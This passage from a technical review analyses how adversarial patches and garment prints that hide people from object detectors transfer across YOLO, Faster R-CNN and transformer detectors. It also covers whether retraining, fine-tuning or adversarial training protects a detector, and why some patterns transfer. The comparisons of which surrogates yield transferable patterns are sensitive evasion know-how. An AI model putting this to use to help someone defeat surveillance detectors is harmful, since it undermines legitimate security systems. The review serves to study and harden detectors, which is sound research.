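Evidence on transformer detectors is scarcer, and two of the studies seem to contradict each other. Bayer and colleagues found that patterns made on RT-DETR were among the least transferable. In *AdvSerial*, Huang and colleagues report the opposite for Deformable DETR, a successor of DETR whose queries attend to a few selected points of the image instead of the whole image. Patterns made on Deformable DETR defeated YOLO models in 74.10% to 74.67% of cases, while patterns made on YOLO models defeated Deformable DETR in only 16.19% to 61.90%.

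*AdvSerial* supports the Deformable DETR result with a further test in simulated scenes with five kinds of weather. The victim was probably YOLOv5, because the accompanying pictures show its confidence scores, but the results table does not name the detector. The pattern made on Deformable DETR was more successful than the one made on YOLOv5 in all five conditions. On a sunny day, for example, the Deformable DETR pattern succeeded in 45.83% of cases and the YOLOv5 pattern in 34.58%. The detector failed on 5.56% of the clean scenes.

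The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the RT-DETR patterns worked poorly even on RT-DETR. Patterns from most other detectors degraded its detection more than its own did, as was also the case for YOLO-NAS. Bayer and colleagues optimized only the highest class score among all predicted boxes, which may have suited RT-DETR badly. Models of this type are not immune, since the white-box attack by Liang and colleagues on its successor, RT-DETRv2, succeeded on most images. The RT-DETR result does not show that transformers are poor surrogates in general. The *AdvSerial* patterns also covered much more of the body than the square patches in the other study, and they were tested on older YOLO versions.

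Transformer detectors vary in how well they resist printed patterns. RT-DETR held up well against patterns from YOLOv7 and YOLOv8, but less well against those from YOLOv9 and YOLOv10. Success rates against Deformable DETR ranged from 16.19% to 61.90%, so the choice of YOLO surrogate must matter a great deal. Huang and colleagues give no success rate for a blank patch on Deformable DETR, so the lower end of that range could be mostly due to occlusion.

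Sparse4D-v3 does have a clean baseline. This driving detector combines images from several cameras over time and, like DETR, uses queries. It failed on 36.01% of clean cases. With T-SEA and AdvReal the failure rate was 36.21%, so these patterns had no measurable effect. The pattern of Thys and colleagues raised it to 40.53%, and AdvSerial raised it to 65.84%. AdvTshirt, which dates from 2020 and had little effect on YOLOv8n, raised it to 64.61%. Strength against newer YOLO models evidently does not predict strength against a detector of this type. The AP changed much less, falling from 59.97 on clean images to 51.91 with AdvSerial.

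Research on digital attacks reports a clearer gap. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (February 2026) compared several attacks under identical conditions and concluded that modern attacks transfer poorly to transformer detectors, such as DINO, a more accurate descendant of DETR. These attacks alter pixels across the whole image rather than adding a patch. The changes are usually too small to notice, and most of the attacks compute a new alteration for every image. Alongside mAP, the benchmark separately scores whether the detector still finds an object and whether it still assigns the right class.

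This applies to person-hiding patterns only by analogy, because none of the four attacks selected for the benchmark is designed to make objects disappear. Two change the class label, one makes the detector report many objects that are not there, and one disturbs the output without a specific target. A printed pattern also works under almost opposite constraints. Its pixels can be changed by any amount, but it covers a small area and has to work in every image. A transformer could resist faint noise across the whole picture and still fail against a conspicuous patch.

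*Corrupting Attention* (August 2026) likewise says that attacks designed for convolutional detectors transfer poorly to transformers. Its own attack is also digital, but it targets the attention in the part of the transformer that processes the image before the queries use it. The alterations transferred between DETR and DINO in both directions, and better than those of earlier methods. Both models had a ResNet-50 backbone, so shared features outside the transformer could explain part of the effect.

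## Transfer to retrained and hardened versions of a detector

Two detectors with the same architecture can react differently to a pattern if training gave them different weights. An operator may therefore keep the same type of model but run a version that no attacker has seen. Developers can retrain the network from new random starting weights or on a different collection of images. They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing to train a finished model, on pictures from the site where it will work, or harden it by including adversarial examples in its training. Few experiments isolate one of these changes.

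### New random weights

Wu and colleagues retrained their two YOLO models and two Faster R-CNN models from scratch, then tested these copies against the patterns made on the downloaded versions. The table shows the AP for people, with the drop beyond that caused by a grey patch again in brackets.

| Pattern made on | AP on the original | AP on the retrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| R50-C4 | 24.5 (21.4) | 24.5 (25.1) |
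| R50-FPN | 23.5 (26.5) | 19.6 (31.2) |
| YOLOv2 | 10.7 (37.3) | 7.5 (39.6) |
| YOLOv3 | 17.8 (47.8) | 36.1 (21.4) |

Three of the four patterns work at least as well on the retrained copy as on the original. Transfer also works in the other direction for Faster R-CNN. A pattern made on the retrained R50-FPN lowers the original's score to 25.4, about 2 points higher than the score with the pattern made on the original.

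The YOLOv3 pattern is the exception. The retrained YOLOv3 scores 57.5 AP with a grey patch and 36.1 with the pattern, so some adversarial effect survives, but the 21.4-point difference is less than half of the original 47.8. Wu and colleagues wrote that "all patches transferred well to the corresponding retrained models", which overstates this result. The YOLOv3 pattern also gained no advantage from sharing an architecture with the retrained detector, since the YOLOv2 pattern lowers AP much further, to 25.7, and a pattern made on the retrained R50-FPN lowers it almost as far, to 36.9.

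New random weights may not be the only reason, because the retrained YOLOv3's training probably differed from the original's in other ways too. Its AP on images without a patch is 74.5, compared with 81.6 for the original, while the other three copies come within a point of their originals. The YOLOv2 pattern also lost strength on this copy, from 47.5 points beyond grey to 31.8, so the copy seems harder to fool with YOLO patterns generally, despite being less accurate. The experiment used only one copy of each detector, so it can't measure how much results vary between training runs.

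Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas (2023) ran a cleaner comparison in *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, although they tested transfer only on cars. They trained two copies of the small YOLOv5 model on the same drone footage, one starting from weights trained on COCO and the other from scratch. A pattern made on the first copy hid 78.1% of the cars from that copy and 75.7% from the second. Occlusion explains only a small part of the effect on the first copy, where a random-noise patch lowered the AP for cars from 87 to 70 and the adversarial pattern lowered it to 27.

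The same pattern hid 79.0% of cars from a large YOLOv5 that had started from COCO weights, and 69.0% from one trained from scratch. Shrestha and colleagues say all these differences fall within the error of their repeated experiments, so the small YOLOv5 shows no measurable loss. They conclude that an attacker needs to know only the victim's architecture. That conclusion is too broad, because every victim was trained on the same drone footage as the surrogate. The result shows that a pattern can still work when the starting weights change but the training images stay the same.

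### New training data

Wu and colleagues also varied the training data. They took patterns made with COCO images and COCO-trained detectors, pasted them onto people in the INRIA Person photographs, and ran Faster R-CNN models trained either on COCO or on Pascal VOC, an older and smaller collection with 20 object classes. The patterns also worked on the VOC-trained models, so a mismatch in training data did not protect the detector. Wu and colleagues found the COCO-trained weights more robust than the VOC-trained ones, although they show this only in a chart. Training on the larger and more varied collection apparently helped more than training on data the attacker had not used.

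Staff, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give reason to expect the opposite, that shared training data makes transfer easier. In *An Empirical Study on Cross-Data Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors*, they trained detectors of one type on image sets that overlapped to different degrees. According to Bayer and colleagues' summary, an attack transfers better the more training data the two models share. Staff and colleagues used Targeted Objectness Gradient (TOG), which makes faint changes across a whole image, so their result is only indirect evidence about a printed pattern that has to work in many scenes.

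Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025) studied this on a larger scale in *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*. They trained six YOLO models on every combination of three public collections of ship images, producing 42 detectors, then tested the attack images made on each detector against all 42. Their version of TOG makes a detector report ships that are not there, and they measured its effect as the relative loss in mAP.

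Manasut and colleagues' averages broadly agree with those of Staff and colleagues. Surrogates trained on a single collection lowered the victims' mAP by 9.4% on average, though this figure is somewhat inflated because it includes attacks by detectors on themselves. For victims that shared no training data with the surrogate, the average of the three reported group means is about 5.3%. Surrogates trained on all three collections did better than those trained on one, but every victim then shared data with them. When Manasut and colleagues excluded shared data, they found no significant benefit from training the surrogate on two collections instead of one.

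The individual collections give a less consistent picture:

| Surrogate trained on | Mean loss in mAP, all victims | Mean loss in mAP, victims without shared data |
|---|---|---|
| ABOships-PLUS | 13.5% | 2.2% |
| SeaShips | 5.7% | 6.4% |
| SMD-Plus | 9.1% | 7.4% |

When victims trained on the same dataset as the surrogate are excluded, only the ABOships-PLUS surrogates lose most of their effect. The average effect of the SeaShips surrogates rises slightly. The choice of victims could explain much of the ABOships-PLUS drop. Manasut and colleagues found that any detector trained on ABOships-PLUS, which has many small vessels, was easier to disrupt, and the exclusion removes exactly these detectors from the ABOships-PLUS results. Shared training data probably helps an attack, but these figures do not show how much.

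*Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, a study of image classifiers, builds on an earlier finding that attacks aimed at a chosen wrong label still work when the two models share no training data, as long as their classes largely overlap. Person detectors always share at least the person class, so an operator who trains only on private footage may reduce transfer without preventing it.

### Fine-tuning on a site's own images

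Operators are more likely to fine-tune a public model than to train one from scratch. The closest test of published patterns on fine-tuned YOLO models is in a master's thesis from the Polytechnic University of Turin, *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection* (Quaranta, 2025), which concerns the detection of drones, not people. Quaranta fine-tuned two versions each of medium-sized YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv10 models, one on real images and the other on the same images plus synthetic ones. He then pasted ten patches from earlier papers, including four person-hiding patches by Thys and colleagues, onto the drones in a test set.

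Most of the patches had little effect. Even the three most effective lowered mAP at an IoU of 0.5 by only 0.2 to 23 points, from starting values between 90.5 and 96.0. All three came from a paper on hiding aircraft from aerial cameras, and the person-hiding patches were all less effective. The table shows the drop in mAP, in points, for the most effective patch.

| Model | Fine-tuned on real images | Fine-tuned on real and synthetic images |
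|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 7.5 | 23.0 |
| YOLOv8 | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| YOLOv10 | 2.8 | 9.8 |

The models in each row have the same architecture and differ only in their fine-tuning images, yet the drop changes by a factor of three or four. Synthetic images made YOLOv5 and YOLOv10 more sensitive to the patch but made YOLOv8 less sensitive. Some of this may be chance. All six models' recall on clean images is a whole percentage, which suggests that the test set contains only about 100 drones, so a few drones could account for a difference of a few points.

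The thesis does not show that fine-tuning broke the patches. Quaranta did not test them on the models before fine-tuning, so they might have failed there too. He also copied them from the published papers, enlarged them, and used them on a kind of object that none of the person-hiding patches was made for. The comparison of the ten patches also has no blank control, so occlusion could account for some of the small drops that remain.

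After fine-tuning, a detector can resist old patterns but still be vulnerable to new ones. New patterns that Quaranta optimized directly against the fine-tuned models reduced detection by all three YOLO versions.

### Training on adversarial examples

Hardening is meant to remove the weakness itself. Adversarial training, its best-studied form, turns training into a contest between the detector and a simulated attacker:

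$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(f_w(x + \delta),\, y) \right]$$

Here x is a training image, y the true boxes and classes, f the detector and w its weights. The inner step searches a permitted set Δ for the disturbance δ that maximizes the detector's loss L. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the disturbed image. The detector learns to find the person despite the disturbance, but this may help only against disturbances similar to those in Δ.

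Li, Zhu and colleagues designed a version of adversarial training for printed patterns, *PBCAT* (patch-based composite adversarial training, 2025). It adds two kinds of disturbance to the training images. The first is a visible patch, placed at random inside an object's box so that the detector can't use it as a clue to where the box should be. The software divides the patch into 64 small squares and keeps the half to which the loss is most sensitive. Each object has a 50% chance of getting a patch, which helps the detector stay accurate on ordinary objects. The second disturbance is a faint change to the whole image, by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels per pixel.

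The faint change matters because a patch covers a small area, while an adversarial garment can cover most of the body. Li and colleagues tried enlarging the training patches, but this made the detector less robust to garments. They suspect large patches destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from. Faster R-CNN trained with square patches alone reached 1.6 AP against AdvTexture, the repeating garment print. Adding the faint change raised this to 24.9, and selecting the most sensitive squares raised it above 60.

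The main tests used three attacks: the patch method of Thys and colleagues, AdvTexture, and AdvCaT, which produces clothing that looks like ordinary camouflage. The table lists AP at an IoU of 0.5 for standard and hardened versions of three detectors. DN-DETR is a later version of the transformer detector DETR.

| Detector | Thys and colleagues: standard / hardened | AdvTexture: standard / hardened | AdvCaT: standard / hardened |
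|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.3 / 77.6 | 0.2 / 60.2 | 0.3 / 56.4 |
| FCOS | 53.9 / 58.0 | 0.0 / 55.1 | 0.1 / 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | 2.4 / 56.3 | 0.3 / 16.8 | 2.8 / 56.8 |

Hardening takes Faster R-CNN from almost total failure against the garment prints to finding many of the people, but its AP is still far below the 92.5 it reaches on the same simulated scenes without an attack. (Li and colleagues report 63.3 instead of 60.2 for AdvTexture in two of their comparisons and do not explain the difference.) The gains are uneven on the other detectors. Hardening barely helps FCOS against the patch, and DN-DETR remains weak against AdvTexture. Hardening reduces Faster R-CNN's ordinary accuracy only slightly, from 96.2 to 95.4 AP on INRIA Person without a patch.

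In these adaptive attacks, the simulated attacker had full access to the hardened detector and optimized a new pattern against it. This is a harder test than transfer because the attacker can search for weaknesses that remain after hardening, whereas a pattern made on the standard model exploits weaknesses that hardening may have removed. The difference mattered greatly for ten other defences that Li and colleagues tested, most of which filter suspicious areas out of the image or suppress unusual signals inside the network. None of them kept Faster R-CNN above 6 AP against adaptive garment attacks.

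*PBCAT* also directly tests transfer to a hardened detector, which scores 95.4 AP without a patch. Patches made on the standard Faster R-CNN with the T-SEA method lowered that model to 31.7 AP but the hardened one only to 90.9. For NatPatch, the natural-looking design, the figures were 54.4 and 86.3. The transferred patches therefore lowered the hardened model's AP by only about 5 and 9 points, and part of that drop is probably due to occlusion.

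Hardening also involves retraining, so new weights alone could have weakened the patches. The experiment did not include a normally retrained Faster R-CNN to rule this out. But the Faster R-CNN patterns of Wu and colleagues were no less effective on retrained copies, so training on adversarial examples probably caused most of the weakening here.

An adaptive test can miss the strongest attack. Optimization can get stuck, and patterns made against other detectors sometimes fool a detector better than those made against it, as Bayer and colleagues saw with YOLO-NAS. Li and colleagues partly checked for this by exchanging patches among their three hardened detectors. They report that each detector resisted the other detectors' patches better than those made against it. Their test with real clothing was much smaller, with four videos from the teams behind AdvTexture and AdvCaT. The hardened Faster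 R-CNN found the wearer in most frames.

Li and colleagues did not harden a YOLO model, although YOLO is the detector family that industry uses most. Their method starts from a backbone already adversarially trained on a large image collection. Such backbones exist for ResNet-50, a standard network, but Li and colleagues found none for the custom networks in current YOLO models, and training one was beyond the scope of their work. They expect the method to help YOLO too, but this is untested.

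### Updates to deployed products

None of these experiments tested a pattern before and after an update to a commercial surveillance product, so whether routine updates break existing patterns remains unmeasured. An update can combine new weights, new training images and different confidence thresholds, and the vendor may not disclose which of these changed. The 28-detector comparison by Bayer and colleagues does not answer the question either, because every model in it used publicly available weights trained on COCO.

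Most patterns in the tests by Wu and colleagues still worked after a complete retraining, so operators have little reason to rely on updates for protection. The Turin results are more encouraging, but they lack a measurement from before fine-tuning. A vendor could provide this evidence by testing the same pattern and a grey patch on the old and new versions of a product, using the same images. Repeating the test with a pattern optimized on the new version would show whether the update had removed the weakness or only stopped the old pattern from working.

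## Why some patterns transfer and others do not

A pattern may transfer because detectors have learned the same visual cues. It may fail because it fits one surrogate too closely, or because the victim works differently from the surrogate. Optimizing against some surrogates also produces stronger patterns than optimizing against others. These explanations can all be partly true. Most controlled tests, in which researchers change the supposed cause and see whether transfer changes, involve image classifiers. Researchers studying person detectors usually explain their results afterwards, without testing the explanations.

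### Shared visual cues

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace transfer to the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst change δ that an attacker is allowed to make:

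$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \geq \rho > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

Many features are useful but not robust, and people may not notice them. Models learn these features in ordinary training because using them improves accuracy. Two models trained on similar data tend to learn the same ones, so a change that reverses such a feature misleads both.

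To test whether classifiers can learn from faint patterns in images, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images very slightly until a standard classifier assigned them to a chosen wrong class. They then relabelled the images with that class, so every label looked wrong to a human. They trained new classifiers on these images alone and tested them on unaltered ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the new classifiers still got 43.7% right when each true class always received the same wrong label, compared with 95.3% after normal training. Learning from the visible content would have led to wrong answers, so the classifiers must have learned from the faint alterations.

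Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on a set of this kind made with ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial images when trained normally. The experiment directly shows that non-robust features are useful, but its link to transfer is a correlation across five architectures. They also accept that adversarial examples can have other causes.

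Printed patterns are conspicuous and do not have to rely on faint signals. Some contain shapes that resemble toys or people, so the cues that detectors share may be quite visible. In the closest experiment on detectors, Staff and colleagues varied the overlap in training data and found that attacks transferred better when the overlap was greater, but they used faint changes to whole images rather than printed patterns.

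A cross-class test by Wu and colleagues also fits the idea of shared cues. They made separate patterns to hide people, horses and buses, and tried each on all 20 classes of Pascal VOC. The table shows AP for five of the classes.

| Pattern | Person | Horse | Bus | Bicycle | Television |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 84.5 | 82.9 | 82.2 | 75.4 |
| Grey patch | 35.8 | 22.7 | 26.9 | 19.0 | 61.8 |
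| Made for people | 5.5 | 8.3 | 13.5 | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| Made for horses | 16.0 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 31.9 | 35.3 |
| Made for buses | 16.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 | 30.6 | 29.5 |

The person pattern hides objects better than the plain grey patch in all 20 classes, and it hides horses and buses better than the patterns made for them. The horse pattern does worse than grey on horses and better than grey in only half of the classes. Wu and colleagues suggest that the person pattern may transfer so widely because people appear alongside most kinds of object in the training photographs. COCO also contains far more people than anything else, so the pattern may have been trained on more varied examples.

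These results compare classes, not detectors, so they don't show that two detectors share a cue. A simpler explanation for part of the effect is that a pattern lowering a two-stage detector's general objectness score will hide objects of every class.

The upside-down pattern performed poorly when Wu and colleagues photographed it as a printed poster at 15 locations, and this is better evidence of what the cues might be. Huang and colleagues cite two views of what image networks rely on. Geirhos and colleagues proposed texture, while Burgert and colleagues more recently found that local shape matters more. Turning a pattern upside down preserves its texture but inverts its shapes, so the poster result fits the local shape view better. People in training photographs are mostly upright, so detectors could well share cues that depend on orientation.

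### Overfitting to the surrogate

A pattern can overfit to the surrogate detector it is optimized against, much as a model can memorize its training examples and then do badly on new ones. The pattern's pixels correspond to the model's weights, and the surrogate is in effect a training set with one example. The optimization can then exploit a quirk that no other detector has. Self-ensemble attacks build on this analogy by randomly varying the surrogate during optimization.

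The best evidence comes from the same poster photographs, which Wu and colleagues used to test two YOLOv2 patterns, one trained on COCO images and the other on INRIA Person, a much smaller and more uniform set. The INRIA pattern had a high success rate on YOLOv2 but did not transfer as well to other detectors. It fooled YOLOv2 in new photographs of new scenes, so it was not merely fitted to its training images. Training on the narrower set seems to have made the pattern more specific to YOLOv2. The experiment varied the training images deliberately, but the two sets differ in content as well as size.

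AdvTexture, the repeating garment print, also looks overfitted, because it works on YOLOv2 but barely affects YOLOv3 or YOLOv5. Cheng and colleagues made the repeating version of DePatch with the same tiling technique and surrogate, but erased random blocks of the pattern during optimization so that no part could depend on the rest. Their print lowered YOLOv3 to 27.94 AP and YOLOv5 to 52.65 AP, while AdvTexture left both close to 90.

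Random erasing is a common remedy for overfitting, so the improvement fits the analogy. But DePatch also uses a different objective, and its print is stronger on YOLOv2, at 24.64 AP against 36.52. Cheng and colleagues tested the separate contributions of their changes only on YOLOv2. They also tracked the pattern's strength during optimization, but only on the training images. A direct test of overfitting would measure the pattern on several victim detectors during optimization and look for a point where it still improves on the surrogate but weakens on the victims.

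Bayer and colleagues looked for visual traits specific to each surrogate in the patterns. They passed all 280 patterns through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and plotted the resulting features in two dimensions using t-SNE. Patterns from the same architecture formed clusters. Those far from the centre came from RT-DETR and a small YOLOv8 model, and they transferred poorly. However, t-SNE mainly preserves which points are close neighbours, so distances across the plot mean little. Colour did not offer a clear explanation either. The small model's patterns had a similar distribution of red, green and blue values to the whole collection, with some differences in hue and saturation.

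Overfitting also cannot explain patterns that work poorly against every detector, such as those made on RT-DETR and YOLO-NAS, because an overfitted pattern should at least work against the detector it was made on.

### Candidate boxes and detector structure

Cheng and colleagues found that their YOLO patterns had less effect on R-CNN models than on most YOLO models, and attributed this to the number of candidate boxes. R-CNN models produce many more, so at least one is more likely to survive, and the person is still detected.

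The argument could also explain why transfer is asymmetric. Patterns should transfer more easily from Faster R-CNN to YOLO than in the other direction. A pattern made on Faster R-CNN has already had to suppress many boxes, so a YOLO model may be no harder to fool. A pattern made on YOLO would have to suppress boxes on Faster R-CNN of sizes and positions that its optimization never covered.

In DePatch's own results, the plain version transfers better from Faster R-CNN to YOLOv2 and YOLOv5 than in the other direction, but the repeating version transfers better from YOLO to Faster R-CNN. In the earlier matrix by Wu and colleagues, YOLO also tends to be the better surrogate. Transformer detectors are a problem for the argument too. Deformable DETR normally has 300 object queries, fewer than YOLOv2's 845 candidate boxes, yet in tests by Huang and colleagues it resisted YOLO patterns much better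 than YOLOv2 did.

Huang and colleagues make a related argument that YOLOv10n, which doesn't use NMS, has no redundant candidates to make up for the ones their pattern suppresses. But their pattern's lead over the next best one was no larger on YOLOv10n than on YOLOv8n.

Box count plausibly explains some of DePatch's results, but no one has properly tested this explanation. Faster R-CNN has a setting for how many proposals reach the second stage, so researchers could change that number while keeping the weights and the pattern fixed. If Cheng and colleagues are right, the pattern should become less effective as the number rises.

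Huang and colleagues attribute transfer results between detector families to family-specific inductive biases, the assumptions that a network's design builds into what it learns. They also cite differences in training objectives and in detection heads, the final layers that output boxes and scores. Yan and colleagues attribute transfer among YOLO versions to shared architectural features. Neither team tested its explanation by changing one of these properties. Yan and colleagues also report strong transfer between YOLO and Faster R-CNN, which shared YOLO architecture cannot explain. Transfer does not require a shared backbone either. The Deformable DETR patterns of Huang and colleagues came from a model with a ResNet-50 backbone and defeated YOLO models, which have Darknet-line backbones, about three times out of four.

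A mismatch between two detectors is the same in both directions, so asymmetric transfer must come from one pattern having a broader task than the other. The scores that Wu and colleagues minimized suggest one possible reason. For one-stage detectors such as YOLO, the score measures the evidence for a person. Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, also has to classify each region as a person, so a pattern that removes this evidence can hurt it too. The score for two-stage detectors measures whether any object is present, and a pattern that lowers only this score may leave YOLO's person score largely intact.

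This explanation fits their matrix, but the set-up may also have contributed. They optimized the Faster R-CNN patterns on smaller images than they used for testing, but kept the image size the same for YOLO.

Huang and colleagues compared YOLOv5's internal features on 525 photographs with their pattern and 525 without it, and found that the pattern shifted the features in a consistent direction. They had made the pattern on YOLOv5, so the comparison describes how it works on its surrogate, the detector used to make it. A study of transfer would have to check whether the pattern shifts a second detector's features in a corresponding way.

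### Gradients, smoothness and surrogate size

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, give the clearest mathematical account. Suppose an attacker may change an input x by an amount δ of length at most ε. Let ℓ be the victim's loss, which rises as the victim does worse, and let ℓ̂ be the surrogate's. For a small change, the victim's loss is roughly a straight line:

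$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta^{\top}\nabla\ell(x)$$

The most damaging change for the surrogate points along the surrogate's own gradient, δ = ε∇ℓ̂/‖∇ℓ̂‖. Inserting it gives the increase in the victim's loss:

$$\Delta\ell \approx \varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell\|\,R, \qquad R = \frac{\nabla\hat{\ell}^{\top}\nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat{\ell}\|\,\|\nabla\ell\|}$$

R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. R equals 1 in a white-box attack. If R is 0.4, the transferred attack raises the loss 40% as much as a white-box attack would.

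The other factor, ‖∇ℓ‖, depends only on the victim. A victim with large gradients is easy to fool with patterns from almost any surrogate, which may be why nearly every pattern works on YOLOv2. R stays the same when the surrogate and victim swap roles, so in this simple model any asymmetry in transfer must come from the victims' sensitivity or from how well the optimization works on each surrogate.

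Demontis and colleagues measured how much the loss of a surrogate, the model used to craft an attack, varies when it is retrained on a fresh sample of similar data. If the loss varies a lot, an attack may exploit a weak spot that exists only in one copy. They trained simpler and more complex versions of several small classifiers to distinguish handwritten eights from nines and to recognize Android malware. The versions differed mostly in the strength of regularization, a penalty that discourages complicated solutions. On the digits, attacks from the simpler version transferred better on average for each of the five types of surrogate. Attacks also tended to transfer better when the gradients of the surrogate and target were more closely aligned.

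Bayer and colleagues found that larger YOLO models usually produce more transferable patterns. This need not conflict with the point above about complexity, because a larger network can represent more complicated functions and may well still have a smoother loss than a small one. Demontis and colleagues also warn that complexity is comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. Bayer and colleagues measured neither smoothness nor gradient alignment, and they used downloaded models, in which a larger size comes with higher accuracy and possibly other differences in training. Their finding is therefore an observed association between size and transfer, and it has exceptions.

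Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, show why a surrogate's smoothness alone is a poor guide to transfer. They measured smoothness by how quickly an image classifier's gradient changes as the image changes, and varied it through adversarial training. Mild adversarial training made a classifier a better surrogate, but strong training made it a worse one. As training got stronger, the loss kept getting smoother, but the gradients became less similar to those of the victims, which eventually outweighed the benefit of smoothness. They say this partly conflicts with the earlier conclusion that more strongly regularized models make better surrogates.

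Zhang and colleagues also tried four common ways of altering training images or labels to improve accuracy. All four reduced gradient similarity and transfer, and the ones that produced the most accurate classifiers reduced them most. Higher accuracy therefore may not explain the advantage of large YOLO models. Another classifier study, *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020), found that stopping a surrogate's training early left it with a simpler loss. Gradient similarity was also related to transfer in that study, but for some models, predictions based on it would wrongly favor longer training.

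This theory applies less directly to printed patterns, because the straight-line approximation holds best for small changes and a patch replaces its pixels completely. A pattern also has to work across many people and scenes, so the relevant gradient is an average over all of them. One result by Wu and colleagues nevertheless suggests that the quality of the optimization matters for detectors. They continued optimizing a finished YOLOv2 pattern on R50-FPN, one of their Faster R-CNN models. AP on R50-FPN rose from 21.5 to 24.2, which means the pattern became weaker against the detector it was being optimized to fool.

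*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, by the group behind the 28-detector comparison, reports a rare experiment that alters the surrogate detector. The researchers made patterns on a standard YOLOv10 model, hardened the model against them, made new patterns on the hardened model, and repeated the cycle. They then tested the patterns from each round on 21 unhardened models from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12. The surrogate's architecture stayed the same, so differences in transfer between rounds must have come from its training or from chance in the optimization.

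When each round of hardening used only the latest patterns, second-round patterns did considerably more damage than first-round ones, but patterns from later rounds were weaker again. This resembles the rise and fall that Zhang and colleagues found in classifiers. When hardening also included all earlier patterns, later ones tended to be stronger, though unevenly so. The researchers suggest that less-hardened models may have internal activations closer to those of the unhardened victims. They did not measure this similarity, so the experiment shows that a surrogate's training affects transfer, but not why.

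### Grey padding

Detectors may also share sensitivities that are unrelated to people. Bayer and colleagues found that all 28 models were sensitive to middle grey, and they suspect that grey padding in the training images is the cause. Training software also uses this shade to fill gaps when it combines several pictures into a mosaic. If the sensitivity does come from training, a plain grey patch could affect many architectures that share the same training procedure, without any optimization.

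They left the hypothesis to future research, and their later work gives it only limited support. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* tested patches in eleven shades of grey, which lowered the AP of a standard YOLOv10 model from 0.59 to 0.52 on average, with a standard deviation below 0.01. Middle grey therefore can't have lowered AP far more than the other shades did, although the patches were smaller than in the first study. Retraining one detector with a different padding colour would test the hypothesis. If it is correct, the sensitivity should move to the new colour.

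## Attacks built to work on many detectors

An ensemble attack optimizes a pattern against several detectors at once, so that it doesn't fit any one of them too closely. Thys and colleagues suggested this approach in 2019. A self-ensemble attack uses a single detector but varies it at random during optimization, to imitate several different models. Both methods have produced patterns that do better in transfer tests than the early ones. But most of the test detectors were closely related to the training detectors, and much of the improvement came from other changes to the attack.

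### What "universal" can mean

Papers on these attacks often call their patterns universal, which can mean that they work across images, object classes or detectors. A pattern is universal over images if it hides any person in any scene. It is universal over classes if it also hides other objects, as Wu and colleagues' person pattern did with horses and buses. A pattern can have either property and still fail on a second detector.

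Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, call a pattern universal if it works on every member of a category, such as all people. They optimized their camouflage (UPC) on Faster R-CNN alone. The objective reduces the number of usable region proposals, pushes the remaining ones towards a wrong label such as "dog", and distorts their boxes. A constraint also keeps each pattern close to an ordinary picture, so it can pass for a clothing print.

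The transfer test used a virtual walking person dressed in eight patterns, spread over clothing and accessories. The table shows the percentage of images in which the detector still recognized the person. VGG-16, ResNet and MobileNet are backbones, and VOC and COCO are the image sets used for training. Both surrogates were Faster R-CNN models trained on VOC.

| Victim | No pattern | Made on VGG-16 version | Made on ResNet-101 version |
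|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16, VOC | 95 | 4 | 10 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101, VOC | 99 | 78 | 6 |
| SSD, VGG-16, VOC | 75 | 13 | 16 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50, COCO | 100 | 85 | 78 |
| Faster R-CNN, MobileNet, COCO | 99 | 51 | 25 |
| YOLOv2, COCO | 100 | 59 | 38 |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 100 | 69 | 71 |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 100 | 72 | 49 |

The VGG-16 patterns nearly defeat SSD, a one-stage detector with the same backbone, but do little to a Faster R-CNN that differs from their surrogate only in its backbone. This suggests that a shared backbone matters more than a shared detector type. But the ResNet-101 patterns defeat both VGG-16 detectors almost as thoroughly as their own surrogate, so detectors built on VGG-16 may simply be easy to fool. Shared training data could also aid transfer, since the ResNet-101 patterns generally do more damage to victims trained on VOC than to those trained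 on COCO.

The UPC team concluded that the patterns transfer well. When the team replaced the patterns with ordinary pictures, the two surrogates lost only one or two points on the walking person, so occlusion explains little of the patterns' effect in those tests. The team did not run this control on the other detectors.

UPC did much worse when later researchers tested it as a single flat patch. In the TriPatch comparison by Yan and colleagues, it leaves eight detectors at 48.62 to 64.21 mAP, on a scale where the clean score is 100. The earlier paper *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (Hu, Kung and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the natural-looking NatPatch design, contains five of the same eight figures and also tests a grey control patch. On Faster R-CNN, the type of detector used to make UPC, mAP is 61.87 with UPC and 61.54 with the grey patch. UPC lowers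 mAP by 24 points more than the grey patch on YOLOv2 and 20 more on YOLOv3, but only 2 more on YOLOv4.

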